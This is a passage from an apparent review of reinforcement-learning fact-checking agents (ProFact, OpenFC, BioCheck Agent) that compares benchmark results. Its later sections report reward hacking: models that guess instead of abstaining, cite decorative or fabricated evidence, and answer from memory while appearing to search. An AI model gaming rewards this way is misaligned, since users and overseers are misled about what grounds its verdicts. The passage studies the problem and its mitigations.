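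They trained ProFact on AVeriTeC's training claims and tested it on the 500 development claims, using four small Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. The main baselines are InFact and HerO. HerO, which Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024) describe in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, came second in the 2024 contest and uses separate models for searching, writing questions and choosing the verdict. Each cell below gives label accuracy, then the AVeriTeC score, both in percent.

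| Backbone | InFact | HerO | ProFact, verdict reward only | ProFact, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.8 / 8.5 | 61.0 / 43.4 | 64.6 / 34.4 | 68.8 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.7 / 23.7 | 67.8 / 42.8 | 62.8 / 31.0 | 70.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9 / 45.3 | 68.2 / 43.6 | 66.0 / 39.0 | 69.6 / 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 / 31.5 | 69.2 / 44.4 | 64.2 / 35.4 | 70.3 / 46.4 |

ProFact beat both baselines with every model and was faster than InFact, taking 7 to 22 seconds per claim compared with 16 to 288. InFact's accuracy with these small models was below the 61% a system would get by always answering "refuted".

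The comparison with HerO is more informative, because HerO's verdict model is also trained. ProFact is 7.8 points more accurate than HerO with the smallest model, but only 1.1 to 2.4 points, or 5 to 12 claims, more accurate with the others. In Yoon and colleagues' own tests, training the verdict stage alone raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 54.0% to 75.2%, which is higher than any ProFact result.

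All the systems in the table used the same evidence store and search budget, which makes the test fairer but changes the baselines. Each system could write at most five questions, whereas InFact was designed to write ten and HerO to use ten question-answer pairs. Both scored higher in their original form, with much larger models.

In the ablation, ProFact without the two intermediate rewards was less accurate than HerO with three of the four models, so the verdict reward wasn't enough. Adding the intermediate rewards raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and the AVeriTeC score by 12.2. The gain in AVeriTeC score is partly circular, because the score counts a verdict only if the question-answer pairs reach a METEOR match of 0.25, and the added rewards train the model to raise that match. Without them, the average match was 0.26 to 0.28, so a small improvement could bring many claims up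 to the threshold. The accuracy gain isn't circular in this way. Yang, He and colleagues removed both rewards together, so it's unclear whether the questions or the answers matter more.

### OpenFC: learning to search the open web

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to run a ReAct-style loop on the live web. At each step the model searches Google, visits a page or gives one of four verdicts, with up to 30 searches and visits per claim. To prevent leakage, the program removes pages published after the claim, pages without a date and pages from fact-checking sites.

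Training had two stages. In the first stage, a 30-billion-parameter search agent worked through training claims while GPT-5.1, a stronger OpenAI model, reviewed every step except the first before the program carried it out. GPT-5.1 could rewrite weak reasoning or a poor query, but it was not given the correct label. If the agent tried to stop without enough evidence, GPT-5.1 corrected the reasoning and had the agent try again. Wang, Qiu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the 4,361 runs that ended with the right label and used more than three tool calls.

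The second stage was reinforcement learning on claims that the new model failed at least once in three attempts. A correct verdict earns 1, correct formatting earns 0.05, and economical searching earns up to 0.15. Only runs with more than three calls can get the search bonus, so the model can't earn it by stopping almost immediately. If the shortest correct run above that limit used five calls, runs with five or six calls get the full bonus, those with seven or eight get half, and those with nine or ten get a quarter.

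The model searched more with the bonus, not less, making 9.1 calls per claim compared with 6.4 without it, though it was also more accurate. The untrained Qwen3-8B made only 2.3. The model may have searched more because runs with three calls or fewer cannot earn the bonus. The second training stage did reduce repetition, and on one dataset the share of exactly repeated queries or page visits fell from 8.3% after the imitation stage to 0.2% after the second. Imitation had introduced much of that repetition, since the untrained model repeated itself only 1.1% of the time.

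The training claims came from AVeriTeC, SciFact and QuanTemp++ (claims about numbers and dates). The next table gives average accuracy on new claims from these three sources and on three datasets the model had not trained on: ClaimPlus (recent claims on many subjects), Climate-FEVER and HealthFC.

| System | Sources used in training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same tools, untrained | 58.8 | 42.4 |
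| OpenFC after the first stage | 66.6 | 48.9 |
| OpenFC after both stages | 84.1 | 56.7 |
| MiroThink, a 30-billion-parameter search agent, with the same tools | 71.3 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 without tools | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with its own web search | 73.8 | 56.1 |

The first row is the controlled comparison, because both versions use the same model, prompt, tools and budget. Training added 25 points on familiar sources and 14 on others. But the untrained model is a plain search agent, not a prompted question pipeline. The two fact-checking systems in the paper, ClaimCheck and DEFAME, ran on GPT-5.1 with their own search procedures, so their lower scores (50% and 53% over all six datasets) are weak evidence on whether training beats prompting. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's built-in search, apparently without the block on fact-checking sites, which may have helped it.

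### An agent that writes biomedical reports

Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, built BioCheck Agent on Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model. The agent searches only PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It can search up to five times and reads the titles and abstracts of up to five papers per search. It then writes a report that lists the evidence on each side, with a quotation from each paper, before it gives a verdict of supported or refuted.

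The reward has four parts. The model gets 1 for the right verdict and up to 0.5 for combining search terms with "and" or "or", as specialists do when they search PubMed. The third part rewards good evidence, and the fourth subtracts the share of evidence that is fabricated. Evidence counts as fabricated if the paper was not among the search results or the quotation does not match the abstract.

For the evidence part, a separate copy of the small model estimates the probability s that each cited abstract supports or refutes the claim as the report says. Estimates of 0.5 or less count as 0. For N pieces of evidence on one side, the reward is the average s multiplied by (1 − e^−N). One abstract with s = 0.9 earns 0.57, and three such abstracts earn 0.86. Because 1 − e^−N levels off quickly, adding more papers soon gains little, and a weak paper lowers the average.

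Training used only about 500 SciFact claims. All the systems in the table use Qwen3.5-4B, and the figures are accuracy in percent.

| System | SciFact | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, no search | 59.2 | 50.2 |
| FIRE, searching Google | 81.2 | 71.9 |
| PubMed agent that returns only a label | 81.2 | 70.6 |
| BioCheck Agent, untrained | 80.1 | 70.3 |
| BioCheck Agent, verdict reward only | 89.0 | 72.2 |
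| BioCheck Agent, all rewards | 90.1 | 77.4 |

The two PubMed agents use the same search tool and limits, so the comparison is well controlled. Asking for a report instead of a label did not improve the untrained model's verdicts, but training did. The trained small model also beat GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model, whose best results with search were 82.7% on SciFact and 74.0% on HealthFC. On SciFact, the model trained with the extra rewards got only about two more claims right than the one trained with the verdict reward alone. The extra rewards helped more on HealthFC, which the model had not trained on.

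### Do the gains carry over to claims from other sources?

OpenFC's average lead over GPT-5.4 with web search shrinks from 10 points on familiar sources to less than one point on unfamiliar ones. Its results on two of the new datasets are also close to what a constant answer would score. Always answering "not enough information" would be right for 56.4% of HealthFC claims, and OpenFC scored 57.3%. Always answering "supported" would be right for 42.7% of Climate-FEVER claims, and OpenFC scored 47.2%.

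An earlier system shows the same pattern. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on claims from FEVEROUS and a similar dataset. Label accuracy rose by 12 and 18 points on new claims from those two sources, by 7 and 9 points on FEVER and SciFact, and by only 1.4 points on HoVer's multi-hop claims.

The models probably learn, in part, how a particular dataset uses its labels. During reinforcement learning, OpenFC's F1 on conflicting evidence rose from 0.33 to 0.76 on QuanTemp++ but fell from 0.34 to 0.29 on ClaimPlus. More than 60% of the claims in that training stage came from QuanTemp++. With only a verdict reward and none of OpenFC's additions, accuracy rose on all three training sources but fell on ClaimPlus from 62.5% to 52.5%, a drop of 16 claims out of 160. Together with the BioCheck results, this suggests that rewarding only the verdict encourages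 habits that suit the training data. Yang, He and colleagues tested ProFact only on AVeriTeC, so it is unclear how well its gains carry over to other datasets.

### Does training discourage abstaining?

If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn no reward, guessing is always the better strategy. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured the effect of such a reward on Qwen2.5-7B in question answering, deleting the evidence for some questions so that the model should have declined to answer them. It declined 47% of the time before reinforcement learning and only 3% to 14% after at most 100 training steps.

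In fact-checking, a model can earn the reward by abstaining when a claim's label is "not enough information". But only 9% of AVeriTeC's training claims have that label, so a model that is unsure will usually do better by answering "refuted". BioCheck Agent's training data had no such claims, so abstaining could never earn its verdict reward.

OpenFC gives claims with this label 1.5 times the usual weight in training. The trained model recognised 54% of these claims on ClaimPlus, compared with 16% for the untrained model. On AVeriTeC it recognised only 11%, compared with 23% for the untrained model, but its abstentions were right 57% of the time, compared with 11%.

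### Can a run earn its reward with decorative questions?

A model could reach a verdict from memory and add questions and citations that play no part in it. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model took a similar shortcut, answering "supported" after checking only one part of a claim. Their system gives the full label reward for a supported or refuted claim only if the model cites all the gold evidence, and half the reward if it cites more than half. Without this rule, the share of Qwen's runs that cited all the gold evidence dropped sharply after about 60 training steps, even though the system still had a separate reward for evidence. The rule exempts "not enough information", so a model can still earn that label's reward without finding any evidence.

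The clearest measurements come from medical question answering. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its statements without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When the agent received the accuracy reward only if its citations supported every statement, that share fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. Adding a reward for good citations, without making the accuracy reward depend on them, left the share at 12.8%.

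ProFact and BioCheck Agent both use the weaker, additive form, so a run with poor questions or evidence still earns the full verdict reward. With the verdict reward alone, BioCheck's accuracy on SciFact rose by nine points, but its evidence quality score fell from 66.8 to 64.0. Adding the extra rewards raised the evidence score to 70.5 and cut the rate of fabricated evidence by 19.6 points compared with the untrained agent. GPT-4o, as a second judge, ranked the three versions' evidence in the same order.

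ProFact's question reward measures resemblance to the annotators' questions, which, as Liu and colleagues noted, are only one of many reasonable sets. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, give the example of comparing drinking in South Africa with drinking elsewhere. A system could ask for the country's rank or for its consumption per person, but the two questions would have little overlap as measured by METEOR. The choice of measure can also change the ranking of systems. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* describes a system that rose from third place in the 2024 AVeriTeC contest to first in 2025 without major changes, and attributes part of the rise to the switch from METEOR to a language-model judge. Yang, He and colleagues report only the older, METEOR-based score.

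OpenFC does not reward the quality of its evidence. GPT-5.1's reviews discourage unsupported reasoning in the first stage, but the reinforcement learning that follows rewards the verdict, the format and the number of calls.

Chen, Zhang and Cai also tested whether their agents used the evidence, by replacing the search results with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the agent whose reward depended on its citations and by 5 points for the one trained on answers alone. The second agent had evidently been answering mostly from memory. The papers on ProFact, OpenFC and BioCheck Agent report no such test.
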